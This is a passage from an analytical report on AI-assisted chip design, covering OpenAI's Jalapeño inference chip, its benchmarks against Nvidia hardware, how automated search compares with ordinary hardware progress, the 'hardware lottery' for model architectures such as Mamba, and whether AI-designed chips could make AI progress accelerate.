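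| 2027 | Production increases, with most of the output late in the year |

The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, and the February date in the table comes from counting back from tape-out. The 16 months that Shan and colleagues report run from the first hiring to tape-out. Lorica also mentions 19 months without explaining the figure. Counted from the late-2024 concept, 19 months would end in mid-2026. Shan and colleagues say the first chips had been under test for three months by late August, which would mean they reached the lab at about that time. However, the timeline OpenAI showed at Hot Chips has its coding model, Codex, running in early 2026, which suggests they arrived earlier.

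Jalapeño's schedule was fast by any of these measures. Dean and Vahdat's best practice allows 18 months for implementation and tape-out together, twice as long as Jalapeño's nine. The difference is smaller over the whole project, for which they allow about three years from idea to production. Jalapeño will have taken at least two and a half years when production starts to increase in 2027. OpenAI announced in June that the chip went "from design to production in nine months", but it had only engineering samples at the time. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that a finished product still depended on testing, manufacturing yield, system integration and software after tape-out.

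新智元 compares the nine months with 18 to 24 months for a typical high-performance chip. If that range includes architecture work, the 16 months are the fairer comparison. A small group can also work quickly without AI. Google needed only 15 months for the first TPU, though it was a much simpler chip.

The chip was revised after the November tape-out, and by August the new version was in the factory, with about 25% better performance per watt. The published benchmarks used the original version.

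### What the models did and what the engineers decided

OpenAI's models worked mainly on the implementation. In its August results, OpenAI credits AI with exploring implementations, optimising arithmetic circuits, and shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification. The engineers didn't write a complete specification at the start. At Hot Chips, they described a loop that resembles the search loops in earlier sections, with people in charge of it:

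1. Simulate language-model workloads on the current design.
2. Change the RTL.
3. Measure the effect on power, speed and area.
4. Verify the circuit, work on its physical layout, and use what they learned to revise the design.

The team wrote its hardware in a language called XLS with help from an internal model. According to ServeTheHome, the team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL. Faster implementation can indirectly improve an architecture by letting engineers test more ideas before the deadline.

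People appear to have made the major architectural decisions. OpenAI says its engineers chose the memory slices, the networks and the use of one chip for every phase to address bottlenecks they had identified. The engineers also chose the objective of reducing both the time a user waits for the complete answer and the energy per token. The timing is consistent with this, since the architecture concept dates from late 2024 and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI began using the models in the design work in early 2025. In FAST, by contrast, the program itself set the size of the arrays and the on-chip memory.

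In remarks excerpted by Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman said that human designers could have come up with all of the models' optimisations. When OpenAI's experts reviewed them, they recognised ideas from their own lists, but about 20 would have taken them another month to reach. He also said the models took weeks off the schedule.

If the circuit optimisations saved about a month, they explain only a small part of the difference between nine months and the usual 18. Help with verification and measurement may have saved more time, but Brockman's estimate doesn't cover it. How much the optimisations improved the circuits is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI put the reduction in the vector unit's area at 8% in August and about 13% in November, and Shan and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't specify the operating conditions behind the August figures.

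Shan and colleagues see the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. They also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and a very capable team. Starting from scratch may have helped too, because the engineers didn't have to support older software. No one has run the same project without AI, so there is no direct way to separate these causes. Futurum reports that Ho has said agents for hardware are much less straightforward than coding agents, which can write a program, compile it and test it.

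### The August 2026 benchmarks

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 systems. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Each system ran three open models that were not designed for Jalapeño: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5.

OpenAI divided each system's throughput by the rated power of its accelerators, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives the throughput per chip. The table shows Jalapeño's peak throughput relative to Nvidia's, and the best latency and speed of each system.

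| | gpt-oss-120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Throughput per rated watt | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| Throughput per chip | 1.1× | 0.8× | 0.8× |
| Time for a full answer, Jalapeño | 1.03 s | 1.65 s | 1.56 s |
| Time for a full answer, Nvidia | 1.80 s | 5.99 s | 5.31 s |
| Tokens per second for one user, Jalapeño | 1,459 | 700 | 694 |
| Tokens per second for one user, Nvidia | 535 | 169 | 182 |

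On the two larger models, a Jalapeño chip does less work than a GB300 chip but has half the power rating. Performance per watt is more useful to OpenAI than performance per chip because electricity supply limits how many chips it can install. A buyer limited by the number of chips might prefer the GB300.

Rated power is only a rough guide to electricity use. Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in these tests, so its rating understates its efficiency, but OpenAI didn't publish equivalent measurements for the Nvidia chips. The ratings also leave out the rest of the system. The 128 chips in a rack have a combined rating of about 90 kilowatts, a little over half of the 160 kilowatts that the whole two-rack system draws. When Shan and colleagues compared throughput by total utility power, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost all settings.

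OpenAI reported Jalapeño's largest advantages with both systems running at the highest speed per user that Nvidia's could reach, which was 535 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120B. At that speed, the GB200 could serve only one user at a time, while Jalapeño could still batch many and produced about 54 times as many tokens per rated kilowatt. This matters for products that need very fast answers, but it is a poor guide to ordinary serving, where Nvidia's systems also use large batches.

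The table also leaves out speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Nvidia's systems can use it, but OpenAI tested Jalapeño without it. When OpenAI turned it on for the GB300 only, Jalapeño's advantage on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in throughput per watt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency. These lower figures are a better guide to the two systems as they stood in August. OpenAI expects speculative decoding to cut Jalapeño's latency by a further factor of three to five at the same efficiency.

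SemiAnalysis did not test the chip independently. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, though the firm's analysts watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab. They also confirmed that the models did as well on a set of maths problems when run on OpenAI's chip as on Nvidia's, a check that would have exposed serious arithmetic errors. They did not run the full benchmark suite, and they saw no results from AgentX, their test of long conversations with many turns. Such conversations put much more strain on the software that stores and retrieves KV caches.

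Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, because it also uses HBM4 and was already reaching customers when OpenAI had only samples of Jalapeño. Jalapeño without speculative decoding produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin did with it in the best public results from July. Per dollar, the two were about equal. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom taking a lower profit margin than Nvidia. Software for both chips was still at an early stage.

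None of these comparisons measures what AI contributed to the chip, because Jalapeño differs from Blackwell in memory, architecture and purpose as well as in its optimised circuits.

### Google, Nvidia and the other developers

The known examples from Google and Nvidia also mostly involve automating work below the overall architecture. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's finished blocks, and 新智元 reports that Google used it for the layouts of three TPU generations. Good placement shortens the wires between blocks, but people have already decided what the blocks are. AlphaEvolve's small circuit rewrite went into a TPU that Google described in 2025 as upcoming. That could be the eighth generation, which Google announced the following April, but the white paper didn't name the chip.

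Google has also researched whole chip architectures, but this work has affected its datacenter chips less directly. Google never built the designs that FAST found, though the search for EfficientNet-X exposed bottlenecks that led to changes in later TPUs. Google says it gave the TPU 8i a large on-chip memory because of the size of KV caches, a decision that engineers could have reached either by hand calculation or with a search program.

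Nvidia's clearest example is the AI-designed circuits in its Hopper GPUs. Its Puzzle search changes the language model instead of the chip.

Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to design chips in-house, according to Axios. Shan and colleagues say that Microsoft's and Meta's programmes have had little success despite many more years of work than OpenAI's. Neither account covers how these companies choose their designs or whether they use automated search. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe hand-written data layout rules for Amazon's Trainium, but those rules belong to the compiler and don't show how Amazon designed the chip.

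## Gains from automated search beside a new hardware generation

AI chips improve every year even without automated search, so a gain from search means little unless it is compared with that progress.

### How fast chips improve anyway

*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that performance per watt grows 40% a year, which doubles it about every two years. At that rate, a 10% improvement in performance per watt equals between three and four months of ordinary progress.

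The per-dollar trend has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, and growth comes in steps. Epoch AI found growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table compares recent generations with the yearly trends.

| Comparison | Performance per watt | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Average year (Epoch AI) | 1.4× | 1.49× |
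| Google's TPU 8t over Ironwood, training | Up to 2× | Up to 2.7× |
| Google's TPU 8i over Ironwood, inference | Up to 2× | Up to 1.8× |
| Nvidia's GB300 over H100, peak speed | – | 2.3× |
| Nvidia's Rubin over Blackwell, serving DeepSeek R1 | About 2–4× (over GB300) | About 1.5–3× (over GB200) |

The TPU figures, from Gupta and Mugazambi, are Google's best cases and describe whole systems. Vahdat attributes the eighth generation's efficiency partly to power management, liquid cooling and networking on the same chip as the arithmetic. The Rubin figures come from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, in which Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared their own Blackwell tests with results that the cloud company CoreWeave measured on a pre-production Rubin system.

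Performance per dollar is harder to compare between companies' chips because their prices may not cover the same things. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100, but the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's includes Nvidia's profit. SemiAnalysis found that Google's Ironwood TPU trails Nvidia's GPUs in raw throughput across most of the range it tested, but that the TPU's lower cost makes up for this in much of that range.

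### What made Nvidia's GPUs faster

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), Nvidia's chief scientist calculated that the peak inference speed of a single GPU had risen 5,000-fold in 12 years, and its energy efficiency 1,250-fold. He divided the increase in speed as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× |
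| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× |
| Die size | 2× |
| All five multiplied together | 4,800× |

Using number formats with an eighth as many bits gave more than an eightfold gain, because a multiplier's size grows faster than the length of its inputs. Complex instructions help because they do more arithmetic for each instruction the chip has to fetch and decode. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules on the older process in Dally's example, which is 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-add. For an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of a matrix, this overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic.

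Smaller transistors account for only a factor of three. The rest of the gain came from decisions about architecture and arithmetic. Search programs are meant to make decisions of this kind, but Dally's list has no separate entry for AI-designed circuits.

His factors describe peak speed, which programs may not reach. The factor for sparsity comes from circuits that skip two of every four weights. According to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody used this feature, because it required pruning and retraining the model.

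An earlier version of the list, in Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), stopped at the H100. Comparing the two lists shows that peak speed rose fivefold from the H100 to the B200. Four-bit numbers contributed a factor of 2, joining two dies into one GPU contributed another factor of 2, and the manufacturing process contributed a factor of 1.2. The second die doubles the silicon, so it adds speed without making the design more efficient.

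The choice of number format also explains why accounts of progress disagree. Dally's 1,250-fold gain in efficiency is 81% a year, twice Epoch AI's 40%. If number formats raised efficiency 32-fold, as they did speed, the other changes improved it by about 36% a year, close to Epoch AI's rate. Epoch AI's per-dollar measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision counts as no gain.

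### Search results by baseline and evidence

The results from earlier sections range from a single adder to Google's whole stock of TPUs.

| Search result | Baseline | Metric and gain | Scope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST, one chip for five workloads | TPU v3 modelled on the same process | Performance per rated watt, 2.4× | Chip and compiler | Simulation |
| Network and Edge TPU searched together | Search over the network only | Energy per image, 9–17% lower | Chip and network | Simulation |
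| EfficientNet-X | EfficientNet at similar accuracy | Speed, 1.56× | Network on an existing chip | Silicon |
| PrefixRL's 64-bit adder | Adder from a commercial tool | Area at equal delay, 25% smaller | Circuit | Synthesis |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | Design without the AI changes | Cell area, about 10% smaller | Part of a chip | OpenAI's estimate |
| AMD's GPU blocks | AMD's own optimised blocks | PPA, up to 14% better | Parts of a chip | Design software |
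| ArchAgent's cache policy | Best earlier policy | Instructions per cycle, 5.3% higher | Processor mechanism | Simulation |
| Google's tile-size search | Compiler without the search | Computing time, about 2% lower | All of Google's TPUs | Production use |

FAST's 2.4-fold gain is the only one in the table as large as the gain from a new hardware generation. Hardware improving at 40% a year would take about two and a half years to match it. But FAST's gain has been shown only in simulation. The gains measured on real hardware, from EfficientNet-X and the tile-size search, came from changing what runs on existing chips.

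The AI-designed circuits in Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and Jalapeño also work in silicon, but nobody has measured their savings there.

### From a smaller block to a better chip

A saving in one block shrinks when spread over the whole chip:

**share of the chip freed = block's share of the chip × saving within the block**

If a matrix unit fills 30% of a die, shrinking it by 10% frees 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the die. The 30% is an illustrative figure from the first TPU, and Jalapeño's share may be quite different. The same formula works for power, with the block's share of the chip's power in place of its share of the area.

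The engineers can use the freed 3% of the die in two ways. They can make the die smaller, which lets a factory fit about 3% more chips on each wafer. Or they can fill the space with more matrix circuits, so that the original 30% of the die holds 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 times as much arithmetic. Peak speed then rises by up to 11% if the chip can supply the extra circuits with power and data, but memory-bound decode might not get any faster.

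Gains also tend to be smaller for a whole unit than for a single circuit within it. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's models improved the power, performance and area of one 16-bit multiplier by 56% over a human design, while the matrix unit became 10% smaller. The comparison is inexact because the first figure covers power, performance and area, and the second covers only area.

### Why the gains don't multiply

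Multiplying the rows of the table would not give a valid estimate of the total gain search could achieve. Nvidia's factors multiply because they describe successive increases in one peak rate, but the speed of a real program depends on whichever resource reaches its limit first.

If a layer needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic and 8 milliseconds of memory traffic, and the chip does both at once, the layer takes 10 milliseconds.

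| Change | Arithmetic | Memory | Layer time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 ms | 8 ms | 10 ms | 1× |
| Twice the arithmetic rate | 5 ms | 8 ms | 8 ms | 1.25× |
| Twice the bandwidth | 10 ms | 4 ms | 10 ms | 1× |
| Both | 5 ms | 4 ms | 5 ms | 2× |

The separate speedups multiply to 1.25×, but the two changes together give 2×. Similarly, FAST's larger on-chip memory was useful only with fusion.

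More often, multiplying the two gains overestimates the combined gain because both methods solve the same problem. EfficientNet-X replaces many of the depthwise convolutions that ran badly on the TPU v3, and FAST builds smaller arrays that run those convolutions well. A chip designed for the original EfficientNet would therefore bring a smaller gain on EfficientNet-X.

### Old baselines

A comparison with old hardware or software can make almost any new design look good. CoreWeave's headline Rubin result was ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, but the Blackwell figure came from a GB200 system running 2025 software. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with a GB300 running July 2026 software and found a lead of about 2 times at up to 100 tokens a second per user, rising to about 4 times at 200.

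At 200 tokens a second per user, Rubin's cost per token was a fifth of the GB200's when the GB200 ran the 2025 software, but a third when it ran the newer software. The newer software had therefore cut the GB200's cost per token by about 40% without any new hardware, although different teams ran the two tests.

Rubin's lead over the GB300 also depends on the operating point. It reaches 5.4 times at 300 tokens a second per user, but only because the GB300 can barely run that fast. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a still larger lead on long coding sessions with a different model. That figure is a maximum, and part of it may have the same cause.

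Operators can also get more work from chips they already have. Google Cloud reports that its TPU v5e chips produced 43% less carbon dioxide per operation in January 2026 than in October 2024, mainly because their average utilisation rose by 72%.

Search studies have the same weakness when they use an old chip as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues published FAST in 2022, the year Dean and Vahdat give for the TPU v4, but compared their designs with the TPU v3. The baseline lacks the v4's architectural improvements, so part of the 2.4-fold gain may be progress that Google's engineers had already made by hand.

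### How much of Jalapeño's lead could come from AI

Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per rated watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Even if the smaller matrix unit had increased Jalapeño's speed by the full 11% in every test, other factors would have to account for a remaining lead of about 1.35 to 1.7 times.

Memory is an obvious difference between Jalapeño and the GB200, whose Blackwell GPUs use the older HBM3E and read 8 trillion bytes a second. Jalapeño has 3.3 times their bandwidth per rated watt, which matters most during decode. It is also made on a 3-nanometre process, while Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre one. Engineers did most of the work on Jalapeño's architecture.

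Nvidia's Rubin has similar memory to Jalapeño and, according to Shan and colleagues, compute dies of about the same size on the same process. Each Rubin die has a peak of 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and is rated at 900 to 1,150 watts, depending on the configuration. This gives 15 to 19 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 19 trillion for Jalapeño. At Rubin's lower power setting, Jalapeño therefore has no advantage in peak arithmetic per watt, even with its AI-optimised circuits. Its better results in service must come from reaching more of its peak, which depends on the architecture and the software.

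AI may have contributed more through the chip's software. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of gpt-oss ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. If those parts had taken up half the running time, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the whole model 1.29 times as fast. The actual share isn't public. This gain comes from programming the chip rather than designing it.

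### Better chips and faster design

Automated design can also be valuable when the chip is no better than a human team's, because the chip is ready sooner. Whenever Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small layout blocks that make up larger circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a report on a conversation between Dally and Google's Jeff Dean, says this used to take eight engineers about 10 months. Nvidia's NVCell program, which combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning, does it overnight on one GPU, and its cells are at least as good as the engineers'.

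Dean and Vahdat describe a similar case, in which automating the layout of a TPU block reduced design time much more than it improved the layout. Human experts needed six to eight person-weeks, while a reinforcement-learning program needed 24 hours and used 2.9% less wire. Across 37 blocks of a recent TPU, the program's layouts were better than the experts' for 26, equal for 7 and worse for 4.

If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, as in Epoch AI's trend, releasing the same chip a month earlier is worth roughly 3%, as much as the area freed in the illustrative matrix unit. The nine months that Jalapeño saved in reaching tape-out would be worth about 35%, though Brockman credited AI with only weeks of that.

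A faster step shortens the project only if that step was holding up the rest of the work. Verification is the longest stage at Nvidia, so cells finished overnight may sit unused until other parts of the design are ready. Even if a search program finished architectural exploration in a day, about two and a half years of Dean and Vahdat's three-year schedule would remain.

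## Whether co-design entrenches today's model architectures

All the gains compared so far come from running known networks faster. A chip tuned to those networks may run a very different one badly, and researchers may then drop the new idea before anyone finds out how good it is. Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

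Hooker's main example is the neural network itself. By 1989 researchers were training convolutional networks with backpropagation, which is still the standard method, but the general-purpose processors of the time were badly suited to large matrix products. The GPUs that changed this were built for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

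A more recent example is the capsule network, an image network that passes information between groups of neurons in an unusual way. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and doesn't claim that capsule networks are better. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that transformers' fit with GPUs helped them spread, but that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better.

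### From workloads to chips and back

According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and the investment pays off only if the chip's intended use lasts more than three years. Developers therefore tune chips for networks that already make money. Similar networks train fastest on those chips, so researchers publish more networks of that kind. Companies deploy them, and they become the workloads for the next chip.

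Engineers have always fitted chips to current models by hand, but a search program can do it more thoroughly because it will sacrifice anything its objective leaves out. Suppose transformers take up 95% of an operator's chip time and another kind of network takes up the other 5%. A design change makes the transformers run 10% faster and the other network run half as fast. The total time becomes 0.95 / 1.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.96 of what it was, so the search accepts the change. If each kind took up half the time, the total would rise to 1.45 and the search would reject the change. Networks that haven't been invented yet take up no chip time, so the search gives them no weight.

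*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that co-design could in this way lock in transformers at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps. For automated search, this is still mostly a prediction, because the feedback has so far run mainly through engineers, apparently even for Jalapeño.

### Fewer operations but more time

EfficientNet-X ran faster than its predecessor despite doing more arithmetic, because it used the chip better. Likewise, a new architecture that uses existing chips poorly can run slower than an established one even if it does less arithmetic.

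In a hypothetical example, a chip that does 200 trillion operations a second trains two equally accurate networks. The newer network needs 60% fewer operations per training step, but few of its operations are matrix products.

| | Established network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per step | 100 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Share of peak reached | 60% | 10% |
| Time per step | 0.83 s | 2.0 s |
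| Time on a chip with twice the matrix speed | 0.42 s | about 2.0 s |

The new network would have to reach 24% of the peak to match the established one. Until it does, a researcher with a fixed budget can train the established network for 2.4 times as many steps, and the next chip doubles that advantage.

In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) timed two versions of part of Mamba, the best-known state-space model, on Nvidia's A100 GPU. One version processes tokens strictly in order. The other groups the steps so that many can run at once, which takes 58% more operations. The grouped version processed 18,002 tokens a second, compared with 585 for the in-order version. On a modelled chip for small devices, which has far fewer arithmetic units, the in-order version was about 2% faster for the whole network.

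Both versions give the same answers, so the researcher loses no accuracy by using the faster one. The disadvantage is greater for an idea that nobody knows how to rearrange into a faster version.

The benefit from a new chip also varies between real networks. *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) found that matrix products took up 62% of the time in a Mamba-transformer hybrid, but only 14% in Graph-Mamba, a version of Mamba for graph data. Doubling the speed of matrix products would therefore make the hybrid at most 1.45 times as fast and Graph-Mamba at most 1.08 times.

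### The transformer-only chip

The start-up Etched built its business on this feedback. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers, and wrote "We believe in the hardware lottery". It said the chips would be useless if state-space models or any other architecture replaced transformers.

Etched argued that programmability wastes silicon. It calculated that only 3.3% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100 do matrix multiplication, and said its Sohu chip would reach over 90% of its peak arithmetic rate, compared with about 30% for a GPU. The economic argument also favours established architectures, since Etched put the cost of a custom chip project at $50–100 million. A 1% saving on $10 billion of inference spending is worth $100 million, which would pay for the project, while the same saving on a new architecture with $10 million of use would be worth only $100,000.

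Two years later, Etched no longer described its product this way. Etched (2026) announced a working chip in June, and the models running on it included Mamba. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) advertises low-voltage arithmetic and memory shared across a cluster, neither of which depends on transformers. In August, StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* reported that the systems were running "non-transformer designs".

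The June announcements don't mention Sohu, so it is unclear whether Etched changed the design or found it more flexible than expected. They also don't give a speed for Mamba, which may run much less efficiently than a transformer. Still, Etched evidently saw a reason to support models other than transformers, even though it had the most to gain from a transformer-only market.

### How Mamba came to use matrix units

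State-space models are a good test case because researchers redesigned them twice with hardware in mind. Such a model reads tokens in order and updates a state of fixed size. In its simplest form:

**new state = decay × old state + input**

With a decay of 0.5, each state is half the previous state plus the new input, so inputs of 8, 4 and 2 give states of 8, 8 and 6. Calculated like this, the states must be computed in order. But the third state can also be calculated from the inputs alone, as 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 6. A chip can therefore compute all three states at once by multiplying the inputs by a triangular matrix of weights. This takes more arithmetic, but matrix units do it very quickly.

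In the first Mamba, every channel of the data has its own decay rates and would need its own grid. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) gave all the channels in a group, typically 64 or 128, the same decay, so one grid serves the whole group. The resulting model, Mamba-2, uses this method within short chunks of text and passes the state from one chunk to the next, which keeps the total arithmetic proportional to the text's length. Its core calculation runs two to eight times as fast as the first Mamba's.

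Dao and Gu say that sharing the decay slightly reduces what the layer can express. In return, the state can be eight times as large with little slowdown. They also rearranged the layer to halve how often chips must synchronise under tensor parallelism, a method developed for transformers. They call the software and training techniques built around transformers a major obstacle to new architectures.

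Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2 is less accurate than the first Mamba when the two are equally efficient at inference. They redesigned the model for decoding, where Mamba does only about 2.5 operations per byte and leaves most of an H100's arithmetic units idle. One version of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much arithmetic on each state it reads, but takes about as long per token as Mamba-2. Fitting the model to the chip in this way also improved it. At 1.5 billion parameters, this version scored 1.2 percentage points higher than the ordinary version of Mamba-3 and 2.2 points higher than a transformer.

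Geens and colleagues see Mamba-3's extra computation as a drawback on small devices, which usually serve one user and have little idle arithmetic capacity. On their modelled chip, it made Mamba-3 slower than Mamba-2 at processing a prompt, by 22% for models with 880 million parameters and 48% for models with 15 million. The two percentages come from different estimators, and the roofline estimator that produced the 48% gives 13% for the larger models.

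The comparison also holds parameter count equal rather than accuracy. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 could match Mamba-2 with half the state size, which would roughly cancel the extra work. Developers can also use the ordinary version of Mamba-3, which leaves out the extra arithmetic.

Mamba's history is strong evidence that hardware shapes the alternatives to transformers, but weak evidence that it prevents their adoption. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Nvidia, Tencent and others have put Mamba-2 or similar layers into large models alongside attention. These layers became widely used after researchers had made them resemble attention, so an idea that couldn't be computed efficiently with matrix operations might still have failed.

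### Separating the software from the circuits

A hardware disadvantage can be fixed after manufacture if it comes from missing software, but not if it comes from the circuits. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested the software side by moving individual functions from three programming frameworks between GPUs and TPUs. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions they sampled failed at least some tests. Of those that worked, 81% ran more than ten times slower than on the GPU. Popular functions failed about as often as rare ones. In JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, 97% of the functions passed on the TPU.

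These results describe software from 2022 and 2023. Timing short functions separately also probably exaggerates the slowdown, because fixed start-up time makes up a larger share of each measurement. Later work suggests that a good compiler removes much of the problem. *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (2026) ran the same Mamba-2 source code on a Google TPU v6e and an Nvidia L40S GPU. Mamba-2's matrix form probably helped, since both chips have matrix units.

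*HEMERA* (2026) allows a rough split between software and circuits for a Mamba-2 model with 2.8 billion parameters:

| System | Share of arithmetic units in use |
|---|---|
| A100 GPU, original software | 15.6% |
| A100 GPU, optimised kernel | 46.1% |
| HEMERA, a design for this type of model | 75.3% |

Better software tripled utilisation on the same GPU, and the specialised design raised it by a further factor of 1.6. This suggests that most of Mamba-2's handicap on the GPU came from the software. Utilisation alone doesn't show which system is faster, because the two chips have different peak rates.

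Researchers have also begun to design hardware for state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to transformers. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several Mamba accelerators and runs Mamba on a programmable array with no circuits specific to state-space models.

### Broad searches and AI-written kernels

Searching over several workloads makes a chip less specialised and lowers performance per watt modestly, by about 14% in FAST's test with five workloads. However, the search can only evaluate designs on networks that already exist. If the workloads are five kinds of transformer, including circuits that only another architecture would use does not improve a design's score.

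Programmable chips leave more room for new ideas, if someone writes the kernels. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a general inference chip. They say that OpenAI showed them the video game Doom running on it, ported using only prompts to Codex. This demonstration shows that the chip can run unfamiliar programs, but not how efficiently it runs them.

The three open models in the August benchmarks are more relevant, since they weren't part of Jalapeño's original production plan. OpenAI says its engineers used Codex with GPT-Astra to bring all three to high performance within two months. The AI-written kernels that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions were for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of gpt-oss. OpenAI also says every new model family still needs its own kernels and optimisations.

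If AI can write good kernels quickly, a new architecture could get them before it has enough users to justify months of expert work. This would considerably weaken the software side of the lottery. But OpenAI's results cover three transformers and no state-space models, and the faster blocks perform the operations that Jalapeño's designers had most reason to plan for. The results also don't show how long the engineers would have taken without AI.

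Kernels also can't add circuits to a chip, so if its matrix units supply 95% of its peak arithmetic rate, an operation that can't use them will never exceed 5% of the peak, however good its code. The remedy is to rewrite the operation in matrix form, as Dao and Gu did, or to build another chip. Automated design could make a new chip cheaper to develop. In FAST's formula, halving the development cost halves the number of chips needed to break even, so a less popular model architecture could justify its own hardware.

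Nor does hardware support guarantee that an idea will succeed, as Nvidia's unused circuits for sparsity show.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The central test would compare a transformer on a chip designed for transformers with an alternative on a chip designed for it. The two networks should be equally accurate, the chips should have the same area, power limit and manufacturing process, and the kernels for each should get the same effort. If the alternative won this comparison but lost on today's chips, hardware would be holding back the better architecture. If it lost even on its own chip, hardware wouldn't be the explanation. A program like FAST could design both chips in simulation. Training the networks would be the expensive part, because they would have to be a realistic size: an advantage at 1.5 billion parameters may disappear in larger models. *HEMERA*'s utilisation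 figures cover only Mamba-2, so they don't provide this comparison.

A cheaper test could show whether automation makes lock-in worse. Researchers could give a search program only the networks known in 2022, then simulate both its chips and chips that engineers designed in the same period on Mamba and other later models. If the searched chips lost more of their advantage on the later models, the search would have specialised them more narrowly than the engineers specialised theirs.

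To test AI-written kernels, one coding model could port a transformer and several other architectures to the same chip, with an equal budget for each. The useful measure is the share of the roofline that each port reaches. A comparison with human-written kernels would make the ports of unusual networks look better, because experts have spent far less time on kernels for those networks. Repeating the test with each new coding model would show whether the gap between transformers and other architectures is closing.

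## Whether AI-designed chips make AI progress feed on itself

OpenAI's models helped engineers design the Jalapeño chip, which will run later versions of those models. If better models design better chips, and the extra computing power leads to better models, the process can repeat. OpenAI described such a cycle when it announced the chip in June 2026, adding that better models also make better products, whose revenue pays for the next generation of hardware.

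The feedback loop already exists on a small scale. By June, engineering samples of Jalapeño were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, one of OpenAI's coding models, in the laboratory. Jalapeño isn't meant for training, but inference chips can help improve models. For example, a model generates many attempts at each task during reinforcement learning, which is inference. AI agents that do research also need inference chips.

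Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools. Such a loop can exist for decades without speeding up progress, because progress accelerates only if each improvement contributes enough to the next.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research on chips and runs on the chips it designs. When performance per dollar doubles, the same budget pays for twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder, because the easiest improvements are gone. The return to research, r, is the number of times the technology doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles.

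If r is 0.5, each doubling of chip performance takes four times as much research as the last. With only twice as many researchers, it takes twice as long. In general:

**time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)**

The table starts from a doubling time of two years, close to the current rate for performance per watt.

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third |
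|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| r = 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| r = 2 | 24 months | 17 months | 12 months |

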